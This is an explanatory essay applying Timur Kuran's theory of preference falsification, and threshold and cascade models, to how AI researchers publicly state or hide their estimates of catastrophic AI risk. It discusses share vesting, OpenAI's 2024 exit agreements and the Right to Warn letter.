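# Preference falsification and the elicitation of honest expert opinion about advanced AI risk

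## Private opinion, public opinion and expert judgement of AI risk

Preference falsification is misrepresenting one's views in public because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in 1987 and applied it mostly to politics, where it helps explain how a government that most of its subjects dislike can look popular, and why such governments sometimes fall with almost no warning. The idea also applies to expert opinion. People who build or study advanced AI may believe one thing about its dangers and tell employers, journalists or legislators another, because being candid could hurt their income, reputation or influence.

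Expert opinion carries unusual weight in assessing AI risk. Nobody can use past cases to estimate the probability that AI will kill most or all of humanity, as an insurer does for house fires, because no such catastrophe has happened. No accepted method derives that probability from a system's design either. Governments and the public therefore rely on the judgement of people close to the technology, who often express it as a p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

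Several such estimates appear in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios news article of September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. These estimates are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers only the next decade and Amodei's may include outcomes short of extinction. Axios also pointed out that people inside a laboratory can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while hardly anyone outside would board an aircraft at those odds.

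Legislators have begun to respond to experts' warnings about AI risk. If experts publicly overstate or understate their private estimates, those public figures are weaker evidence, however well informed the experts are. A listener could correct for a distortion of known size and direction, but usually knows neither.

### What Kuran meant by the term

*Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) models a society that chooses policy by open voting while pressure groups compete for support. Each person has a private preference, the one he would express in a secret ballot. When deciding what to advocate, he also weighs social pressure and the satisfaction of keeping his integrity, and he falsifies his preference when he gains more than he loses by doing so. A policy with few private supporters can therefore win strong public support.

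Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, defines a person's public preference as the one he conveys to others, and his private preference as what he "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted on the economics website Econlib). Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. For whole groups, public opinion is what people say to others, and private opinion is what they would say without social pressure. Newspapers use "public opinion" for the results of anonymous polls, which come closer to private opinion in Kuran's sense.

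The definition depends on what a person would say under no pressure at all, which nobody can observe. A secret ballot or a talk with a close friend only approximates this, and friends exert pressure too. The pressure also need not exist yet. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), a study of public alarms over environmental hazards, describes an official who thinks a waste spill is harmless but hedges in case the public later decides otherwise. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance. An AI researcher could hedge for the same reason without ever having seen a colleague suffer for speaking.

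Self-censorship means withholding a view without asserting a false one. In *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, Kuran called preference falsification the broader idea, because a person can also join a conversation "on the opposite side of where you would like to belong". He recalled a university economics department under pressure to hire more women. Most members were willing, but many privately worried that deciding in advance to hire a woman might mean sacrificing quality, and nobody said so in the department meeting. Those who kept quiet about the worry were censoring themselves, while any who shared it but spoke warmly for the plan were falsifying their preferences.

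Tact can be hard to distinguish from preference falsification, because the definition covers some politeness. The synopsis of Kuran's book at the bookseller Powell's gives the everyday example of a guest who praises a bland dinner. A doctor who keeps bad news from a dying patient doesn't fit the definition, because he acts out of kindness and isn't hiding a preference of his own. For expert testimony, a workable test is whether the listener is left with a wrong idea of what the expert thinks. By that test, a researcher who waits for a better moment to speak, or gives the same estimate in gentler words, is only being tactful.

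We can't tell from the spread of experts' answers whether they are being honest. One researcher may sincerely put the risk at 2 per cent and another at 40 per cent because they reason differently about how hard it will be to control very capable systems. Experts may also give similar answers because the evidence is good, because they copy one another, or because dissenters keep quiet.

It is easy to confuse people who have changed their minds with people who are hiding their opinions. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two ways in which other people's statements influence a person. Someone with little information of her own may come to believe a claim because others appear to believe it, while someone who remains unconvinced may endorse it to avoid censure. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads her to an estimate of 20 per cent, which she then lowers to 8 per cent out of respect for colleagues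 who say 5. She is being honest if she reports 8 per cent as her considered view. A colleague who still thinks 20 per cent but says 8 to fit in is not being honest, though both report the same number.

### Wants and beliefs

A p(doom) is a belief about how likely an outcome is, not a preference about that outcome or about what governments should do. The term "preference falsification" therefore fits statements of p(doom) badly. Kuran uses a second term, "knowledge falsification", for the same act applied to beliefs about facts and probabilities.

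Kuran and Sunstein distinguish three things that a person can hold in private and misstate in public. A risk judgement is a perception of the danger people face, a risk preference is a ranking of alternative risks, and a policy preference is a ranking of ways to regulate those risks. Misstating a risk judgement is knowledge falsification, and misstating either of the other two is preference falsification. Their example is Love Canal, a contaminated residential area in New York State that became a national scandal in the late 1970s. An official there would commit knowledge falsification by endorsing a report of grave danger while knowing of data that made it suspect, and preference falsification by feigning approval of a plan to relocate the residents while thinking it ludicrous.

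People who misrepresent their preferences often misrepresent their beliefs too, since anyone who pretends to favour a plan needs reasons to offer for it. But one can occur without the other. A researcher might openly state a p(doom) of 20 per cent but pretend to support her employer's pace of development, which she would privately like to slow.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), a paper on revolutions that nobody foresaw, describes the reverse case. In 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini publicly declared that the Shah of Iran's monarchy was about to collapse, but that spring he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. His goal was never in doubt, but his forecast changed with his audience. Whether this counts as knowledge falsification in the strict sense depends on his motive, since a leader who keeps up his followers' morale may be acting more from strategy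 than under pressure. The same doubt applies to an expert who rounds a probability up or down for effect.

Popular writers tend to use "preference falsification" for pretending to believe something as well as pretending to want it, as the blog post *Preference Falsification* does. Separating the two is useful for AI risk because a person may answer "How likely is extinction?" honestly and "Should companies slow down?" dishonestly, or the reverse. The answers also have to be checked differently, because a probability can in principle be compared with events, although a forecast of extinction offers little chance to do so, while events cannot show a want to be false.

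Kuran and Sunstein insist that neither term carries a moral judgement, and they mention cases where falsification does good, such as when an ignorant person in a meeting goes along with well-trained professionals for fear of looking foolish.

### Toward calm or toward alarm

Falsification also comes in degrees. At the extreme, a person asserts the opposite of what he thinks. Kuran and Sunstein list milder forms, such as suppressing a doubt about a report, exaggerating enthusiasm for a policy, and presenting mild concern as intense fear "or vice versa". The reverse case, presenting intense fear as mild concern, matters for AI. Most of the cases in their article are scares in which social pressure inflated a minor danger, but they add in a footnote that the same process can dampen concern about very serious dangers.

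In one of their illustrations, a graduate student plays down the danger of a toxic spill to her sceptical advisors, then exaggerates it to reporters eager for a scientist to quote, so neither audience hears what she thinks.

In AI, an employee with shares in a frontier company has reasons to sound calm, and so does a company that fears regulation. A researcher whose friends and funders regard low risk estimates as naive has reasons to sound worried. A company may also gain from alarm, because a product that could endanger the world sounds powerful. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's statement for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at 2 trillion dollars. The article favoured neither reading and noted that prominent figures had voiced similar fears for years. The wording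 of the statement cannot settle whether he was too candid, as the first reading implies, or exaggerating, as the second does.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company tells her sister over dinner that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. The next day a reporter asks her about extinction, and she replies that "the risk is manageable". That afternoon her team discusses launching a new model, and she thinks the launch is reckless but says nothing.

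The researcher's remark to her sister at dinner is the best available evidence of her private opinion, though she may have adjusted it for her sister too. If her sister is anxious about AI, the researcher may have overstated the risk a little to show sympathy, or understated it a little to reassure her.

Her reply to the reporter, that the danger is "manageable", is hard to classify. It is mild knowledge falsification if she wants him to conclude that she considers the danger small, and says it because she fears her employer's reaction. But she may honestly believe that the danger stands at 20 per cent on the present course and that better safeguards would bring it close to zero. The economist Loury (1994) argued in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* that speakers on sensitive subjects fall back on euphemism and platitude when the risk of upsetting part of the audience is too great. A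 vague phrase protects the speaker because no one can show that it is false. To classify her answer, an analyst would have to ask her for a number under conditions where giving one could not hurt her.

Her silence in the meeting is self-censorship. She asserted nothing false, and mainly withheld her preference that the company not launch. If the chair had asked everyone who supported the launch to raise a hand and she had raised hers, that would have been preference falsification.

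Her colleagues in that meeting may share her doubts. If each takes the others' silence for agreement, the team is in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. On Hidden Brain, Kuran gives the example of friends who sit through a film that few or none of them wanted to see, because each thought the others wanted to. They then thank the host, which makes another film likely next time.

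A questionnaire would not necessarily reveal her 20 per cent. Sensitivity bias is error in survey answers caused by respondents' concern about how an answer will look or how it may harm them. It can affect even surveys that promise anonymity if respondents doubt the promise or suspect that their job title and years of service would identify them.

### What would count as evidence

Preference falsification is evident when the same person or population gives different answers and the only change is in who will learn the answers and know who gave them.

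Kuran and Sunstein describe a study with nearly this design, by Lynn Sanders. All her interviewers were black and asked the same questions, but black respondents who believed that their interviewer was white gave less liberal answers about police brutality and the fairness of the legal system. In another study they cite, many white students criticized essays more gently when they believed that black students had written them. This difference disappeared, or in some cases reversed, in settings that ruled out communication across racial lines.

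A researcher studying opinion on AI risk could randomly split the staff of one laboratory in half and ask everyone for their p(doom) on the same day in the same words. One half would sign their answers for their managers to read, while the other half would answer in a way that could not be traced to them. If the group is large, the two halves should hold about the same private opinion on average, so a gap too large for chance would have to come from whether people's answers were exposed.

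Even a clean result of this kind has limits. A gap shows that some answers in at least one condition are insincere, but not which ones. If the graduate student thinks the chance of serious harm is 10 per cent, but tells her advisors 3 per cent and the reporters 25 per cent, the gap is 22 points and neither answer is her real opinion. Averages can also hide falsification. If ten researchers all privately believe 10 per cent, and five say 5 per cent while the other five say 15, the public average equals the private average even though everyone has misreported. Anonymity may also change how carefully people answer, since those who sign their names may think harder.

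Many observations that look like evidence of preference falsification have other possible explanations. AI company staff may give lower risk estimates than academics because optimists choose to work at companies, or because staff know things that outsiders don't. An expert whose p(doom) rises over two years may have learned something new. An anonymous survey and a signed statement may differ because different people responded to them, a form of nonresponse bias (the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't).

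Conduct is also weak evidence of private opinion. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) gives the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that the person would rather riot than stay out, but they may not care about changing the government and may just think it dangerous not to join. By the same reasoning, working at an AI company does not show that someone believes AI is safe.

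People's admissions that they have misrepresented their views are more informative, though less so than they seem. Econlib reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88 per cent of whom said they had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. Students could truthfully say this after doing it only once in several years, so the figure is little evidence of how far private opinion on campus differs from what students say publicly on any given question.

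People's claims that they used to hide their real opinions deserve the most suspicion when they are made after public opinion has changed. On Hidden Brain, Kuran described a New York Times reporter who went to Prague after the fall of communism to look for Communists and could not find one. People who had built careers in the party now said they had only been playing along. Some surely had been, but admitting to having believed was by then hazardous, and Kuran conceded that after such a change it is hard to tell the sincere believers from the falsifiers. If alarm about AI becomes the respectable opinion, people who were never worried will have the same reason to say they always were.

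## How a person decides to speak, and how silence lasts or breaks

Kuran's model of preference falsification, in the terms of his 1995 book, begins with a person weighing three kinds of utility as she decides what to say in public. Intrinsic utility is what she gains if her statement changes the outcome, as when a researcher who wants a launch delayed objects and her company delays it. Reputational utility is what she gains or loses from other people's reactions, which range from praise and promotion to ostracism. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks, or the discomfort of misrepresenting herself.

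Kuran left intrinsic utility out of his 1989 paper on revolutions, where he calls expressive utility "integrity". One person among millions has almost no influence on who governs, so Kuran assumes that people take the outcome as given, however much they care about it, and decide whether to speak by what will happen to them personally. This assumption fits a nation better than a meeting of ten people, where one objection can stop a plan. It also fits a junior researcher better than someone as prominent as Geoffrey Hinton.

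### Where the threshold comes from

Kuran places each person's private opinion, *x*, on a scale from 0 (wholly with the government) to 1 (wholly with the opposition). *S* is the share of people he expects to side with the opposition in public. The reputational reward for backing the government is f(1 − S), and the reward for backing the opposition is F(S). Each reward grows with the size of that side's following, because members of a movement give one another company, support and a sense of importance. N is the satisfaction of integrity, which is greater the closer a person's public position is to his private one. He joins the opposition when

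F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

which is the same as

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S).

The left side of the second line is how much more comfortable he would be opposing the government than backing it. The right side is how much more reputation he would gain by backing it, and it shrinks as the opposition grows. His threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal, which is the share of others who must already be speaking before he will. A person who objects more strongly in private has a larger left side and so a lower threshold.

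*Now Out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, puts the same idea in terms of costs. A person reaches his threshold when the external cost of joining the opposition, such as losing his job or going to prison, "falls below his internal cost of preference falsification" (quoted in Posner, *Introduction to Activism*).

Expressive utility explains why some people hold out. The economist Gordon Tullock had earlier proposed a theory of revolution based on personal gain and loss alone, in which everyone changes sides as soon as the opposition offers better rewards. Kuran objected that the Shah of Iran's supporters didn't all switch at once, and that some stayed loyal at great risk to themselves even after he had fallen. On his account, those who most preferred the Shah stayed longest because they would have lost the most expressive utility by pretending otherwise.

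### Ten researchers

Suppose ten researchers work in a laboratory where the accepted line is that the danger from AI is negligible. Each can repeat the line or give a real estimate. The first to give a real estimate loses 50 units of reputation, and this loss shrinks by 5 units for every colleague who has already spoken. Repeating the line causes one unit of discomfort for each percentage point of risk that the researcher privately believes in. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 40 per cent therefore speaks once two colleagues have spoken and the loss has fallen to 40 units, so her threshold is two people.

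These figures are invented, but they show that a group's average opinion can be a poor predictor of how many of its members will speak.

| Group | Thresholds (people already speaking) | Private estimates (per cent) | Average estimate | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50, 40, 40, 35, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 27 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 27.5 | 10 |
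| C | 1 for everyone | 45 for everyone | 45 | 0 |

In group A, the researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks regardless of what others do. The next two would each speak only if they saw two people speaking, and they see only one, so no one else speaks. To a visitor, the one who speaks would look eccentric, and the other nine would seem content with the accepted view.

Group B differs in one person, whose private estimate is 45 per cent rather than 40, which raises the group's average by half a percentage point. She speaks after the first speaker does, which prompts the researcher with a threshold of 2 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. A chain like this, in which each person who speaks brings the next person to their threshold, is called a cascade.

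Private opinion need not have changed. The same researcher's estimate might still be 40 per cent, but an offer from another employer might reduce her penalty for speaking honestly by 5 units. Her threshold would again be 1, and everyone would speak.

Group C is the most worried of the three, yet nobody in it speaks. Each member would speak if one colleague did, but no one is willing to go first.

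The original version of this example is in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does.

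In his model, G(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r is active now, a share G(r) will be active at the next step. The share stops changing when G(r) = r. In group A, this happens when one person in ten is active.

Granovetter had adapted the threshold idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, in which people leave a neighbourhood once too few of their own colour remain. Granovetter took people's preferences as given and studied only how they combine. Kuran went further, deriving the threshold from private opinion and social pressure and explaining why people hide the opinions it depends on. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann also applied threshold models to the uprisings of 1989, as Slee recounts in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012).

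### What sets off a break

People decide whether to speak based on how many others they expect to speak, so expecting silence can prolong it. In one of Kuran's worked examples, everyone publicly supports the government. Support for the opposition falls back to zero if people expect it to be below half the population, but grows to 80 per cent if they come to expect more than half. In another example, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, and it wins everyone once people expect its share to exceed 20 per cent.

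Kuran measures how explosive such a situation is by its "revolutionary potential", which is the size of the change a revolution would bring minus the jump in expectations needed to start it. This is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first case and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. An outside observer would see the same unanimous support for the government in both.

Kuran considers three kinds of change. People may come to expect a larger opposition, which can start a revolution if conditions are already right. The rewards and penalties may shift, which can both create those conditions and start a revolution. Private opinion may also turn against the government, but in his model this can't start a revolution by itself. In one case, a fifth of the population comes to side wholly with the opposition in private, but nobody says so publicly. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted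 merely because it was hungry". His result requires that nobody be willing to speak first whatever the penalty. Group B has such a person, which is why a small change in one colleague's opinion was enough there.

The triggers of revolutions are often small or even popular measures. Kuran thinks relaxed repression did much to start the Iranian revolution. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed some open trials, partly to avoid seeming to yield to American pressure over human rights. In Petrograd in February 1917, women marching for Women's Day met people queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers and hundreds of off-duty soldiers looking for distraction. The Russian monarchy fell within four days. Days earlier, the British ambassador had reported "nothing serious". The CIA also misjudged Iran, calling it stable 16 months before the Shah left.

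Kuran observes that few citizens will poll their neighbours to discover hidden discontent, because whoever runs the poll spends time and money while others get most of the benefit. Opposition leaders have more reason to make discontent visible. Ayatollah Khomeini's strikes and demonstrations showed Iranians how many others opposed the Shah, although Khomeini himself didn't know the true number.

People may still hide their preferences after a silence breaks. When the opposition in Kuran's model wins everyone's public support, its supporters include people who privately prefer the old government. Kuran thinks fear of such turncoats helps explain why new regimes persecute people who fought for them.

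### When silence changes what people think

Kuran's 1989 model assumes that only outside shocks change private opinion, which is reasonable over a few weeks of street protest. Over decades, silence can also change private opinion, because people cannot learn arguments that nobody makes. Living Economics, an economics teaching website, gives the example of someone who may never think that women should have the same education as men because they have never heard the idea.

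The same could happen in AI research. Suppose a laboratory's older staff privately believe there are good reasons to expect catastrophe but never mention them. A new colleague hears only the arguments against those reasons, and after some years she sincerely believes the danger is slight. An anonymous survey would record her opinion correctly and detect no falsification, even though her colleagues' falsification helped form that opinion. As the older staff retire, fewer people are hiding their views, so the silence becomes less likely to break. A group that never voices its doubts about the case for catastrophe could pass on excessive worry in the same way.

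This effect also makes a cascade harder to interpret. People who break a silence usually give arguments, and some listeners will find them convincing. Of the ten researchers in group B, the first few to speak may reveal what they already thought, while later ones may have been persuaded by what they heard. This process is plausible, but to test it we would need to know what people would have believed if the arguments had circulated freely.

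The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann offered a related account of how silence builds, which she called the spiral of silence. People notice which opinions seem to be gaining or losing support, and those who think theirs is losing keep quiet for fear of isolation. The opinion then appears to have less support, so more of its holders fall silent. Kuran relies on the same feedback, but he also gives a central place to the discomfort of misrepresenting oneself. This helps him explain who resists the pressure to conform longest and how a silence can end abruptly.

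### Can anyone test the theory?

Nobody can observe a threshold directly. A supporter of the theory can explain a lasting silence by saying that people's thresholds were too high, and a broken one by saying that some event lowered someone's threshold. Neither outcome tests the theory if the supporter infers the thresholds after seeing the outcome.

Kuran criticized rival theories on similar grounds. He noted that Marxist historians explain the 1917 revolution by pointing to the many strikes of the preceding decades, but overlook how many fewer of these took place in the final decade than in the one before. After any revolution, a writer can find enough grievances to make it look inevitable.

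In *Now Out of Never*, Kuran defends his theory by arguing that it makes a definite prediction, that revolutions will keep taking the world by surprise. Posner explains that this is because we cannot know each person's threshold. The example of the ten researchers supports this defence by showing that the unpredictability follows from the model and isn't just an excuse for failed forecasts. One person speaks in group A and ten speak in group B, yet even an anonymous survey accurate to within one percentage point could not reliably tell the groups apart.

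The prediction that revolutions will come as a surprise is still weak, because they would also surprise everyone if they happened by chance, or if millions of people suddenly and sincerely changed their minds. Kuran grants that some great changes come gradually, for example after long civil wars. He restricts his 1989 paper to revolutions that nobody foresaw, so its cases cannot show that revolutions in general are surprising.

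*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports an attempt to test Kuran's model with computer simulations of many individuals responding to one another. Such simulations can show whether his assumptions make cascades possible but rare, as he claims, but not whether real people have the thresholds he assumes.

A better test would be to measure private opinion independently before the silence breaks. If an AI company's staff had already been giving high risk estimates anonymously while sounding calm in public, a sudden run of public warnings would fit Kuran's account. If they had sounded equally calm in anonymous and public answers until some alarming event, and then more worried in both, the better explanation would be that they changed their minds. Without earlier measurements, it is hard to tell which explanation is right for the warnings that AI company staff made in 2026.

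Such measurements would also let researchers check the order in which people speak. Among people who face the same penalties, those with the strongest private views should speak first. Telling a random half of a group that many colleagues privately agree with them should make that half more willing to speak, even if their own opinions stay the same. Researchers could instead ask people directly how many others would have to speak before they did, but few people can reliably predict what they would do in a situation they haven't faced.

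Kuran acknowledged in 1989 that the data were scarce, partly, he thought, because nobody collects data until a theory gives them a use. He welcomed work at Noelle-Neumann's Allensbach Institute on ways to track private opinion and how it differs from public opinion. He also warned that publishing such findings can change events. An announcement that a country is close to revolution might start one, or prompt the government to prevent it. In the same way, if a published survey showed that most of a laboratory's staff were privately worried, each of them would learn that others shared the worry.

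### Ngo on coups and speaking up

Richard Ngo worked on AI alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI before becoming independent. His review essay *Power Lies Trembling* (2025) combines Kuran's ideas with Naunihal Singh's theory of military coups. Singh spent a year interviewing people on both sides of coups in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983. He concluded that officers want above all to join the winning side, so they act more on what they expect others to do than on which side they prefer. This explains why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. An officer who doesn't believe the broadcast may still join the plotters if he thinks other officers will believe it.

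Meetings can work the same way. If a few people begin by confidently supporting a coup and then ask for objections, the silence that follows makes everyone seem to agree, even when almost everyone is opposed.

Ngo cites Kuran's book for a 1970s study in which 18 per cent of white Americans favoured segregation but 47 per cent believed that most whites did. A misjudgement that large could keep people quiet. But the study came after the civil rights reforms of the 1960s, so it doesn't show how far people misjudged one another before the reforms.

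Ngo concludes that people should state their real beliefs more often, because more people may agree with them than it seems. He also disputes the idea that one voice hardly matters. People in similar positions tend to reason alike, so one person's decision to speak is evidence that others are deciding the same, including people who will never hear about it. This is a reason to speak under evidential decision theory, in which an act's value depends partly on what choosing it indicates about the world, but not under causal decision theory, in which only the act's effects count.

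Ngo's argument deserves more weight the more similar people are. In Kuran's model, people differ in how strongly they object, so someone with a threshold of 0 learns little about her colleagues from her own willingness to speak. In group A, she speaks alone and bears the full penalty.

Ngo himself lists several limits of threshold models. They ignore degrees of support and allow only two positions, though most people are noncommittal on most issues. They also leave out the momentum of past changes and treat everyone as responding to the whole population, when people mostly respond to those around them. These limits are serious for expert opinion about AI, because a researcher can raise her public estimate from 2 per cent to 5 and later to 10, with no single moment at which she breaks her silence, and a change of mood in a company's safety team might never reach its product teams.

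One reader applied the model to AI in a comment on *Power Lies Trembling*. The reader argued that people can now say extinction is a real possibility without seeming crazy, but that nobody dares to call for the spending or regulation such a probability would justify, because everyone sees everyone else doing nothing. If so, people are more candid about their beliefs than about the policies they want. But the reader also thought that people take others' inaction as a sign that there are good reasons to ignore the risk, and anyone who does so is sincerely deferring to others. Another reader compared AI to climate change, where many people accept that the danger is real but still resist paying to reduce it.

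## What speaking out costs inside an AI company

An employee who publicly calls her company's work dangerous may lose shares, a promotion, friends or the job itself. In Kuran's model, each of these potential losses raises her threshold for speaking. Social penalties usually shrink as more people speak, because colleagues find it harder to shun twenty critics than one. But a contract that takes away a critic's shares can cost her just as much however many others have already spoken.

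A small fixed penalty can stop a cascade. In the earlier example of ten researchers, everyone in group B eventually spoke. Suppose their laboratory adds a contractual penalty of 5 units for anyone who speaks, however many others already have. The researcher who went first could bear a loss of 50 units, but she now faces 55 and stays quiet. Everyone else was waiting for someone to start, so the number of speakers falls from ten to none.

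### Shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own property) in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves normally keeps her vested shares and forfeits the rest. Dismissal is therefore expensive for someone with unvested shares, but she can reduce the loss by waiting for more of them to vest before she speaks out.

A hypothetical researcher holds vested shares worth $2 million, and another $1 million will vest each year for the next three years. She wants to tell a newspaper that her company's work is dangerous, and she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance she would be fired for it. A new employer would give her shares worth $400,000 a year, so being fired would cost her $600,000 a year for three years, or $1.8 million. The expected cost of speaking out is therefore $360,000. If the company can also cancel her vested shares,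 she could lose $3.8 million, and the expected cost rises to $760,000.

Suppose she would give up as much as $100,000 to say what she thinks, and each colleague who has already spoken lowers her chance of dismissal by one percentage point. She speaks once the expected cost is $100,000 or less. The table shows what happens if she waits, assuming the share price stays level and she receives no new shares.

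| Years she waits | Vested and unvested shares | Expected cost of speaking first, vested shares safe | Colleagues who must speak before her | Expected cost of speaking first, vested shares revocable | Colleagues who must speak before her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2m and $3m | $360,000 | 15 | $760,000 | 18 |
| 1 | $3m and $2m | $240,000 | 12 | $840,000 | 18 |
| 2 | $4m and $1m | $120,000 | 4 | $920,000 | 18 |
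| 3 | $5m and none | $0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | 18 |

Under ordinary vesting, the cost of the interview falls to zero, and she eventually speaks without waiting for anyone else. An outsider might think she had changed her mind, when she had only been waiting for her shares to vest. If the company can revoke vested shares, the cost rises with every year she stays. Real companies often grant new shares each year, which would keep the cost above zero even under ordinary vesting.

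Shares may also affect what she sincerely believes. Someone with $5 million invested in a company has a motive to find the case for its safety convincing. If she comes to believe it, she isn't falsifying her opinion when she says the company is safe.

### Careers, friendships and the work itself

Managers decide who gets promoted and who works on the newest models, and they rarely have to explain their choices. A researcher who misses a promotion after objecting to a launch may never learn whether the objection was the reason.

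It can be hard to tell whether a company fired someone for speaking out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an article calling for stronger legal protection, report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive that January. Weeks earlier, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account is true, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. Those who suspect retaliation will be more reluctant to object, even if they are wrong.

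Few companies train frontier models, so a bad reputation at one of them hurts a researcher's prospects in the industry. AIWI, a nonprofit that surveys frontier staff about barriers to speaking up, lists six employers whose staff may take part: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A researcher known for embarrassing her employer might find all six wary of hiring her. The same reputation could help her get a job at a university or a safety charity, so how much speaking out hurts her depends partly on where she wants to work next.

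Loyalty also raises her threshold for speaking out, because a public warning can hurt people she likes. It implies that her teammates are doing something reckless, and it may reduce the value of their shares as well as hers. The discomfort of harming them offsets some of the satisfaction of being honest. She would feel this discomfort even if her employer gave up every means of punishing critics.

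Some people join AI companies to make the technology safer, and they may need access to unreleased models to do that work. For them, dismissal would also end the work, and some stay quiet to keep their influence.

In Kuran's model, among people who face the same penalties, those with the strongest private views speak first. But an employee who puts the danger at 40 per cent may value her safety work more than a colleague who puts it at 5 per cent, so she has more to lose by being fired. The most worried people in a company could then be among the last to speak.

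### OpenAI's exit agreements

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal company information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even based on public facts. A researcher bound only by confidentiality could still say publicly that she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, but she might not be able to describe the test results that persuaded her, so listeners would have less reason to believe her.

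OpenAI used both kinds of agreement when staff left. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, after two prominent departures (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

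Piper's second article, quoted by the blogger mhlakhani (2024), reported that a termination letter gave departing staff only 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. In return for the non-disparagement agreement, OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned. Business Insider, citing Vox, quotes an employment lawyer who called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

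The best-known refusal came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by declining to sign. His choice differs from that of the researcher in the invented example, who faces a 20 per cent chance of dismissal. The terms let OpenAI take his equity as soon as he refused, before he had criticised anyone, so he had to estimate whether it would.

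Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the day after Piper's first article. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

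Piper's second article, on 22 May, cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. Business Insider reports that he had signed the 10 April 2023 incorporation documents for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the leaked documents suggest that he did know. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though executives sign long papers without reading every clause. OpenAI's vice president of people signed the letter that set the 60-day deadline, and its chief operating officer signed the non-disparagement agreement.

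OpenAI then withdrew the terms. The LessWrong post *OpenAI fallout* quotes a memo, seen by CNBC, in which OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also said it would not enforce any non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. A spokesperson added that the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones.

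Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat may still have worked, because the company had no reason to carry it out against people who kept quiet. The terms also made former employees' public statements misleading as a group. Former employees could praise OpenAI but not criticise it, and the secrecy clause stopped them from explaining their silence. A journalist who heard no complaints from them might reasonably have concluded that they had none.

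We cannot tell from any of this how many people left with criticisms they wanted to make. Some may have signed without hesitation because they had nothing bad to say.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

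Four of the five signatories who still worked at one of the companies signed anonymously, compared with two of the eight who had left. Current employees have jobs and unvested shares to lose, so we would expect this pattern if the risk of such losses keeps people quiet. The numbers are very small, though, and people who sign an open letter are not typical of their colleagues.

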